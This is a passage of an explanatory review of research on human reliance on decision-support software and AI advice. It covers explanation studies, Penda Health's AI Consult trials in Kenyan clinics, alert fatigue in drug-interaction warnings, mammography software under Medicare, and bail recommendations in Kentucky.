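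The same review covers a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant. Because every surgeon followed this order, some of that increase could also have come from looking at the scan again.

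Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose a reason explanations might do harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with advice from an AI. About half also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's estimate. The researchers had altered the inputs so that the AI was wrong half the time. After seeing the advice, people corrected an average of 0.6 wrong answers and changed an average of one right answer to a wrong one, so they would have done slightly better without the AI.

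In a questionnaire, participants who thought the AI was transparent tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result. People with either attitude gave up more right answers for wrong ones. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can both help people scrutinise advice and encourage them to hand over the decision.

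The explanations had little effect, though. Seeing them had a correlation of 0.04 with changing to a right answer and 0.11 with changing to a wrong one, and in a sample of 200 either could be due to chance. The larger effects connect attitudes with behaviour, but the researchers measured attitudes after the task, so some people may have decided that the AI was competent because they had just followed its advice. The experiment makes the proposed mechanism plausible but is weak evidence that explanations caused people to make more mistakes.

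### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld argue that these disappointing results have a common cause. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

Mazes illustrate the argument. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A check is worth making whenever

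time to check < chance that the tool is right × time to solve

Suppose solving a maze takes 60 seconds, following the tool's suggested route takes 10, and the tool is right 80% of the time. A user who checks every route, and solves only the mazes where the route fails, takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds on average. Checking saves time as long as it takes less than 48 seconds. If users could check the answer only by solving the maze, the tool would save no time for those who wanted to be sure.

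Even a poor tool can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly alone and gets advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise when the AI is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, they will get 82% right.

Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. A route that runs into a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. And if the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a route to one does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each.

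To support their argument, they sorted 29 published results. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people using the AI did no better than whichever of the two did better alone. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and people using the AI did better than either alone. In the other three, people using the AI also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations.

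The pattern is striking but easy to overstate, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations in the successful one as verifiable and those in the failed one as not. People in the successful experiment could interact with the AI, which is a real difference, but somebody who had not seen the results might have classified the two experiments differently. The successes also involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, whereas many of the failures involved predicting things like reoffending or income, where people may have had little to contribute with any explanation.

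A better test keeps the task the same and varies how easy the explanation is to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this in five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, and in some conditions explanations reduced overreliance. They conclude that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefits, and that overreliance is not an inevitable result of how people think. This supports the argument about verification and adds the condition that people must also have enough reason to check.

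### Sources and contradictions in language models' answers

Language models can give sources, which should make their answers easier to check. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 adults in the United States, who each answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

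The table shows how often participants ended up with the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show the overall accuracy these figures imply with a tool that is right half the time, as Theta was, and with one that is right 90% of the time. The last column assumes that people would treat the better tool's answers as they treated Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy if tool is 50% right | Accuracy if tool is 90% right |
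|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with the right answers and less with the wrong ones. (People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no explanation or sources because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

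When the tool was wrong half the time, people did best with sources alone. If it were right more than about 57% of the time, they would do better with both sources and an explanation, because the explanation would lead them to accept enough right answers to outweigh the additional errors. But someone who copied a tool that was right 90% of the time would score 90%, well above any of these figures. With an accurate tool, the main problem would be that people rejected too many correct answers.

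Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When participants did open one, they were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but left them closed. They also took about twice as long. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. They therefore still gave the wrong answer in most of these cases after opening a source, although the sources were genuine and tended to be accurate. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people opened them.

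Explanations may even discourage people from checking. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing to support it, participants said 65.3% of the time that they would ask a follow-up question. An explanation reduced this to 27.6%.

Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. For example, it said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing the two numbers, without opening a link. They agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. So contradictions helped some people notice the errors, but most still gave the wrong answer.

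This is a problem for the strongest form of the verification argument, because an explanation can make an error easy to find without making people look for it. The evidence comes from only three self-contradictory answers, and Kim and colleagues did not vary the contradictions experimentally. The participants also received $3.75 for about 15 minutes' work on questions that meant little to them, and they might have been more careful if their own money or health had been at stake. But people also ask language models many everyday questions that matter just as little to them.

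### Explanations matched to the user's trust

A tool could also change its explanations according to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

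Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

When trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer. When trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the cases where the AI gave them, the supporting reasons improved accuracy by 10% to 19% and the opposing reasons by 8% to 20%. People also became better at telling which advice to accept. The supporting reasons reduced the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates by 9% to 38%, and the opposing reasons reduced it by 19% to 36%, whereas accepting more or less advice at random would not have changed it.

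Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. The doctors were less accurate overall with supporting reasons for every answer than with no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see an explanation for every answer see many misleading ones and stop taking explanations seriously.

Part of the improvement may have come from slowing people down. Participants who received supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance among people with high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust, but it appeared before the advice, when they had nothing to consider yet.

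The method would be difficult to use at work, because few doctors would rate their trust after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people used the tool, but could not do it accurately enough. Each condition also had only 20 doctors, and they learned immediately whether the AI had been right, which doctors seldom do in practice.

### When poor explanations can account for non-use

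An explanation can only affect people who see it, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the main reason a farmer never opens a program or a hospital never installs one. MYCIN could justify almost every step of its reasoning, but no hospital used it in routine care. QMR, the diagnostic program from Pittsburgh, could show doctors which of a patient's findings a suspected disease did not explain, and its sales still faltered. The doctors who gave up the heart-disease calculator in Pittsburgh said it had told them nothing new, which a better explanation would not have changed.

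Explanations could still affect adoption indirectly. MYCIN's developers argued that doctors have to understand a recommendation well enough to take responsibility for it, so some may refuse to use a program that gives no reasons. The 1981 survey suggests that many would say they'd refuse, though they might not do so in practice.

Poor explanations are a more plausible cause of non-use when people read the advice, doubt it, and have no practical way to check it. The doctors who distrusted the AI in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment were in this position, and they accepted more of its correct diagnoses when they saw supporting reasons. People who keep rejecting good advice because it lacks an explanation may eventually stop asking for advice.

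Explanations can also make a tool worth consulting by making its answers quicker to check. In the earlier example, a four-minute check of a tool that was wrong in 10% of cases was worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $60. If the tool linked to the relevant passage and the user could check it in 30 seconds, the threshold would fall to $7.50, and many more decisions would justify a check. This assumes that the passage is enough to verify the answer, as it might be for the maximum dose of a drug but not for whether a particular patient will respond to it.

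Some advice cannot be verified even with an explanation. A grower who uses a crop simulation can check that it has the right soil type and sowing date, but not how much rain will fall before harvest. A forecast can turn out to be wrong even if the reasoning behind it was sound. The grower therefore has to judge the program mainly by how often its past forecasts were right in similar conditions.

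## Fit with the work: timing, effort and interruptions

Advice has to arrive before the decision is made, and getting it must not take more time than the person can spare. When software fits badly into the working day, people may not consult it because it is awkward to use, or they may see so many warnings that they dismiss them unread.

### One piece of advice in a Nairobi clinic

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried several ways of fitting advice into a consultation. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions during a visit.

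AI Consult responds with a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can keep their decision unchanged.

AI Consult reads the notes clinicians are already typing into the patient's record, so they don't have to enter anything twice. Users of INTERNIST-1 had to re-enter each patient's findings in the program's own vocabulary.

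Timing was harder to get right. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and taking them back was uncomfortable. If the check came too early, the clinician hadn't yet written enough for the advice to be useful. Penda settled on running the check whenever the clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moved to another.

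The warnings also had to be worth the interruption. In early tests, AI Consult gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed the clinicians' note-taking too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Because of another fault, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, unfinished note, which could produce a string of inappropriate warnings. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians were delayed even when there was no warning, because they waited in case one was coming.

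Once many clinicians were using the tool at the same time, it became too slow to give advice when they needed it. Penda rewrote the code so that responses averaged less than three seconds. It also preferred a fast model to reasoning models, which can do better on difficult medical questions but take longer to answer.

Finally, the staff also had to adapt to the tool. Some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. This was a major change for some.

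### Trials of decision support in medicine

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 studies to find which features make these systems succeed. The systems significantly improved practice in 68% of the randomised trials. The strongest predictor of success was giving advice automatically as part of the clinician's work. The other predictors were recommending an action instead of only assessing the patient, giving advice when and where the clinician made the decision, and using a computer to produce it. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 succeeded.

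Eight years later, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, analysed 162 trials and found no significant link between automatic advice and success. Systems that presented advice inside electronic records or ordering systems were less likely to succeed than others (odds ratio 0.37). If a separate program had a 70% chance of success, a similar one inside the record would have a 46% chance.

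The two results are partly compatible, because automatic advice doesn't have to appear inside an electronic record. In the 1970s, a computer at a hospital in Indianapolis checked the records of the next day's patients each evening, and staff attached printed reminders to the front of the patients' charts. Doctors received this advice automatically and at the right time, without a message on a screen.

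The reviews also covered different systems. Kawamoto and colleagues included some that did not use a computer, and their search ended in 2003. Roshanov and colleagues included only computerised systems, in trials published up to January 2010. They suggest that a prompt may work well alone but lose its effect when a record system shows several others beside it. This is plausible, but they had no data on how many other alerts clinicians saw.

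A third reason is that some features in Kawamoto and colleagues' study may have appeared important by chance. They tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, only 23 of which were failures. A common rule of thumb requires at least ten failures for each feature tested, which would mean 150 failures, or about 460 comparisons at the same failure rate. Roshanov and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting their main analysis to six features.

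But neither review can show that a feature caused success, because both mostly compare different systems in different hospitals. Roshanov and colleagues could not account for leadership, training or how easy the systems were to use. They also found that developers who tested their own systems were much more likely to report a benefit. David Lobach, who had worked on the 2005 review, wrote in an editorial response, *The road to effective clinical decision support*, that evidence on what makes such support effective was "sorely lacking".

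The second review's most striking result was that systems had 11 times the odds of success if they required clinicians to give a reason for overriding advice, though the plausible range was 2 to 64 times. For a system with a 50% chance of success without this requirement, adding it would raise the chance to between 66% and 98%. Typing a reason takes a few seconds, so the requirement may make clinicians read the advice. It may also make them accept advice they disagree with, because accepting is quicker.

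Roshanov and colleagues counted a system as a success if its effect was statistically significant, however small. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, measured the size of the effect in 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. Decision support increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In a typical trial, the share was 39% without decision support and about 45% with it, so more than half of patients still did not receive the recommended care.

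Health outcomes changed even less. In 30 trials that reported outcomes such as reaching a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. A reminder can improve health only if the doctor acts on it and the recommended care helps the patient.

All the systems Kwan and colleagues included showed their advice inside the clinical record, so such advice can work, though its average effect is modest. Systems that required a reason for overriding the advice did better by 4.8 points, and those that let the clinician carry out the recommendation directly did better by 4.4. If a warning recommends a blood test, for example, the doctor can order it from the same window instead of searching for the right form. Both differences also come from comparing separate trials.

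The results varied widely. A quarter of the trials reported improvements of between 10 and 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain the variation with the features they examined. They suggest that hospitals often choose an alert because it is easy to install, without asking whether it addresses the cause of the problem. For example, a doctor may prescribe a powerful antibiotic to a very sick patient for fear that the patient will get worse, and even a well-timed message about the drug's approved uses does not address that fear.

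### Why most alerts are false

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings, including important ones, after seeing too many that are irrelevant. It arises because serious dangers are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 10 would cause a serious interaction with another drug the patient is taking, and the software detects 9 of them. The table shows how the number of false alarms depends on the share of harmless prescriptions the software flags.

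| Harmless prescriptions flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Even when software wrongly flags only 5% of harmless prescriptions, 98% of its alerts are false. A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it will nearly always be right and will rarely see any harm from doing so.

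Reading all the alerts would still be worthwhile. At ten seconds each, the doctors would spend a little over nine minutes for each dangerous prescription they found. But it is hard to stay attentive through more than 50 false alarms to catch one real danger, and the doctors spend their own time while the benefit goes to the patient.

A less sensitive detector can therefore protect more patients. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold, and the software now detects only 8 of the 10 dangerous prescriptions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones instead of 5%. If doctors read one alert in five before the change and read them all afterward, they will read alerts for 8 dangerous prescriptions instead of roughly 2.

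### Override rates and the measurement of fatigue

Doctors dismiss most warnings about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

These figures alone do not show that doctors are making mistakes, because a doctor who judged every alert in the table's first row correctly would still override 98% of them. The evidence on how many overrides were wrong is poor. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides was 3.2% in some studies and more than 90% in others. Only five of their 44 studies assessed what happened to patients. The reasons doctors recorded were little help either, because a common one, "Will monitor", could reflect a careful plan or just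 a wish to close the alert window quickly.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a usable definition of alert fatigue. Only one review had a way of measuring it, which was just to count alerts. Three reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

The lack of a measure matters because different problems need different remedies. Ray and colleagues argue that if doctors were tired of alerts in general, they would override every type at a similar rate, but in one study they discuss, the rates varied. Inappropriate overrides were most common for drug interaction warnings, although doctors dismissed some other types more often. This suggests that the doctors underestimated the danger of interactions. Making the severity clearer might therefore help them where showing fewer interaction warnings might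 not.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall below an established baseline rate of appropriate responses. This would separate fatigue from the reasonable dismissal of bad alerts, but someone would have to judge whether each response was appropriate. It would also be hard to apply in a hospital that has shown alerts for years, because its doctors may already have been tired of them when the baseline was measured.

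### Removing alerts and making them harder to dismiss

Hospitals can reduce false alarms by reviewing their alerts and removing or refining the bad ones. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee did this through a competition called Clickbusters, described by McCoy and colleagues in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022). In two three-month rounds, staff reviewed 84 alerts, and their changes reduced the total number of alerts by more than 70,000 a week, or about 15%. This spared clinicians some interruptions, but the number of alerts doesn't measure whether they paid more attention to the ones that remained.

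The opposite approach is to make an important alert very hard to dismiss. Strom and colleagues tested such an alert in a 2010 randomised trial, which Roshanov and colleagues summarise. It warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. A doctor who tried to prescribe one to a patient taking the other could proceed only by confirming that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or by contacting the pharmacist. In the control group, pharmacists called the doctor and recommended stopping the combination.

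Doctors who received the alert abandoned the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

Preventing overrides also prevents doctors from using information that the software lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. The rule against combining the drugs was good in general, but for some patients the delay was more dangerous than the interaction. The trial doesn't show that the alert did more harm than good overall, because a delayed treatment is much easier to identify than a bleed that was prevented. But a hospital needs to be very confident in a warning before making it this hard to override. Asking for a reason is milder because the doctor can still proceed, although some may still comply for fear of being blamed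 if they dismiss a warning that proves right.

### Advice on request and advice without asking

Software that gives advice only on request doesn't interrupt people, but they often don't request it. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies of systems that health workers could choose to use or ignore. On average, the workers used the systems in 34.2% of the cases where they could have. In studies that counted people instead of cases, about two-thirds of clinicians had used the system at least once, so many who tried it did not make it a habit.

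The true figure may be lower, because only 12% of otherwise eligible trials reported how often people used the system, and researchers may be more willing to report high use. When a trial with a disappointing result doesn't report use, readers can't tell whether the advice was bad or nobody looked at it.

In this analysis, clinicians used a system more when its developers had formally checked that the patient data it needed were available and accurate, and when the project dealt with other obstacles to the recommended treatment, such as the cost of a drug. A doctor has little reason to consult a program that recommends something the patient cannot afford. None of the features that predicted use concerned the content of the advice or the design of the software. Kouri and colleagues treat these results as exploratory, and most of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

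Schools have had a similar problem. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, although it was easy to reach, and their small gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without one. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much students would learn from the tutor if they used it regularly.

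Clinicians also had to request advice from Penda's first version of AI Consult, by pressing a button and choosing which part of the visit they wanted feedback on. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, which is high for decision support. But people who have to ask can only get help with problems they suspect. If a clinician makes ten mistakes and has doubts about four of them, advice on request can correct at most four.

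In a Michigan Public story (2026), a clinician named Njeri described how the later, automatic version had helped catch a child's condition. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri had not suspected the problem, so a tool that waited for a question would probably not have helped.

Automatic advice reaches these cases, but it also interrupts many others. Penda's colours are a compromise, since clinicians have to attend only to red alerts. Warnings can also go to someone else first. At Duke University Hospital, nurses monitored the Sepsis Watch program and called the doctors.

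### What changed when Penda supported its staff

Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from the end of January to mid-April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. AI Consult also ran invisibly for the other half, so the researchers could compare the two groups' responses with what the tool would have recommended.

During the first month, clinicians received training but little further encouragement. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who could not, although Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good.

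Penda then gave its staff more support. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others. Managers discussed cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Clinicians also learned how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

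Independent doctors rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had it.

| Kind of error | First month | After active support began |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% lower | 16.0% lower |
| Treatment | 4.3% lower | 12.7% lower |

The researchers attribute much of the improvement to active support, but other factors may have contributed. Penda had also made AI Consult faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month, and clinicians had gained experience. The plausible ranges for the two periods also overlap. Still, *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* concluded that combining decision support with other measures probably makes clinicians more likely to follow guidelines.

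Clinicians' first decisions also changed, which is further evidence that they were paying attention. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and barely changed among those who could not. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out, as Dutch wheat growers said they had with EPIPRE.

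A green tick was no guarantee of good care, however. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where AI Consult's last response on treatment was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. The colours were informative, but a clinician who took green as proof that the treatment was right would have overrelied on the tool. (The raters often disagreed with one another about what counted as an error, so these figures are approximate.)

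Because the raters saw only the notes, some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write down missing details, and a complete note can make the same treatment look better justified. Among patients who answered a call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study and helped to analyse it, and developers' own evaluations tend to be more favourable than independent ones.

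### The later trial

Another team, which included some Penda staff and had Gates Foundation funding, then ran a trial to measure patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

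Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. Once adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but chance could explain the difference. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

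The tool did improve the notes. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. It cost about four cents a patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so neither price nor time was a serious obstacle. About 98% of patients under usual care avoided treatment failure, which left few bad outcomes for the tool to prevent. Kwan and colleagues found a similar pattern in older systems, which improved recorded decisions with little measurable change in health.

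Clinicians could also have made more use of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the recommendations mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since so few recommendations were bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been underreliance, though clinicians may have known things about their patients that were not in the notes.

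The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, whereas Penda had encouraged its use earlier in the year. The two studies don't establish whether that encouragement made the difference, because they measured different things and neither randomly assigned clinicians to receive support. The trial also began only four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult already and may have kept the good habits they learned from it.

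### What conversational AI makes easier

With conversational AI, users don't have to learn a program's special vocabulary, and they avoid most of the waiting. When the AI can read existing notes, as AI Consult does, they also avoid the extra typing.

But when people have to describe the problem themselves, they need to know which facts matter. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested this by giving 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asking them to identify a possible condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked.

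Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them.

Transcripts of the conversations suggest two causes. Participants often left out important details when consulting the models, so the models answered an incomplete version of the question. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants did not reliably pick out the good ones.

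The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were acting out scenarios and had no symptoms of their own. A person in pain might describe it more fully, but might also leave out something they did not realise was a symptom. The result does not carry over directly to clinicians who use OpenEvidence, because doctors know which details to include and should have less trouble.

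A tool that reads the record avoids this problem only if the record contains the important facts. AI Consult can flag that a clinician has not recorded a child's temperature and prompt for it. It is much less likely to detect a symptom that the parent never mentioned and the clinician never asked about.

More accurate AI should also reduce false alarms, though rare dangers will remain hard to detect without some. In the prescription example, even when the software wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 harmless prescriptions, half its alerts were false. As AI makes new checks easier to add, a hospital could install so many that total interruptions rise even as each check becomes more accurate.

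## Payment, liability and who has the final say

When a doctor, judge or manager who uses advisory software makes a wrong decision, most of the harm usually falls on the patient, the defendant or the firm. But these decision-makers have their own interests, such as fees, re-election or staying out of court, which can make it rational for them to ignore good advice or follow bad advice, even when they know exactly how accurate it is.

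### The decision-maker's own payoffs

Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about a patient, and the patient loses 100 points if the decision is wrong, whoever made the mistake. For the patient's sake, the doctor should follow the program whenever it is more likely than not to be right. But the doctor may also be blamed for a mistake, and the amount of blame may depend on whether they followed or overrode the program. The table shows the losses for the patient and for doctors in two hospitals.

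| Who bears the loss | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Overrode good advice | Overrode bad advice | Worth following if chance of being right is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Doctor whose colleagues distrust the program | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Doctor whose hospital expects staff to follow it | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |

The last column is the loss from following bad advice divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from overriding good advice.

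Suppose the program is 80% likely to be right. A doctor with sceptical colleagues can expect to lose 18 points by following it (20% of 90) and only 8 by overriding it (80% of 10). But overriding it raises the patient's expected loss from 20 points to 80.

At the other hospital, a doctor knows something about the patient that makes the advice only 30% likely to be right. This doctor loses 7 points on average by following the advice and 27 by overriding it, so they follow it even though they think it is probably wrong. Teaching either doctor more about the program's accuracy would not help, because both already know it.

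Most doctors also care about their patients. The first doctor would follow the good advice if they gave the patient's loss more than a sixth as much weight as their own, and the second would override the bad advice if they gave the patient's loss more than half as much weight as their own. Blame is therefore most likely to distort decisions when the doctor has a lot to lose and the patient has little.

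### Mammography software and Medicare

Payment can lead people to use software that does not improve their decisions. Computer-aided detection programs mark suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again. They spread through American clinics after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for their use. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared about 625,000 screening mammograms read with or without the software and found no gain in accuracy.

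Early tests had been more encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been passed as normal. Thirty-one of the women had been diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The radiologists identified 32.2% of the cancers without the software and 42.1% with it. But with the software they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer for further tests, up from 16.9%.

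Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening than in this test. If 5 in every 1,000 women had cancer and the software had the same effects, then for every 2,000 women screened it would detect one extra cancer and cause about 140 unnecessary recalls. Even that may be too favourable, because the test used cancers that had already been missed once, and radiologists need less help with the easier ones. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues noted in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008) that the software's effectiveness in practice was in dispute.

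The timing does not prove that Medicare caused the spread. The software was new, and radiologists may have hoped it would protect them from lawsuits over missed cancers. But a fee for each use gives a clinic a financial reason to consult a tool, even if the tool never improves a decision.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Blame is harder to observe than payment, but a June 2011 change in Kentucky's bail law gave economists a way to look for its effects. Soon after an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The officer tells the judge whether the defendant has a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested, according to a points system based mainly on criminal history. Judges already received these risk levels before the change, which added a recommendation not to require money from defendants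 at low or moderate risk.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. If recommendations only inform judges, this one should have made no difference, because judges already knew the risk levels. If recommendations also protect judges from blame, judges should have released more defendants without requiring payment.

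An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), models this reasoning. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court or being rearrested, and the judge would lose 100 points if this happened after a lenient decision. The expected loss from leniency is 15 points. If the judge demands money, there is a 50% chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, in which case the judge loses 20 points. The expected loss is then 10 points, so the judge demands money. But if the judge can point to an official recommendation, and this reduces the blame from 100 points to 60, the expected loss from leniency falls to 9 points. The judge now chooses leniency, although the prediction is still 15%.

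After the law changed, lenient decisions rose by about 50% for defendants at low or moderate risk, compared with those at high risk, for whom the law made no recommendation. Some of this increase may have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

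The recommendation also affected decisions in cases where judges learned almost nothing new from the risk level. The share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points among defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors.

These results fit the theory about blame, but they don't rule out other explanations. Judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the right to set policy. Some may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving a reason for overriding it, although a reason as short as "flight risk" was enough.

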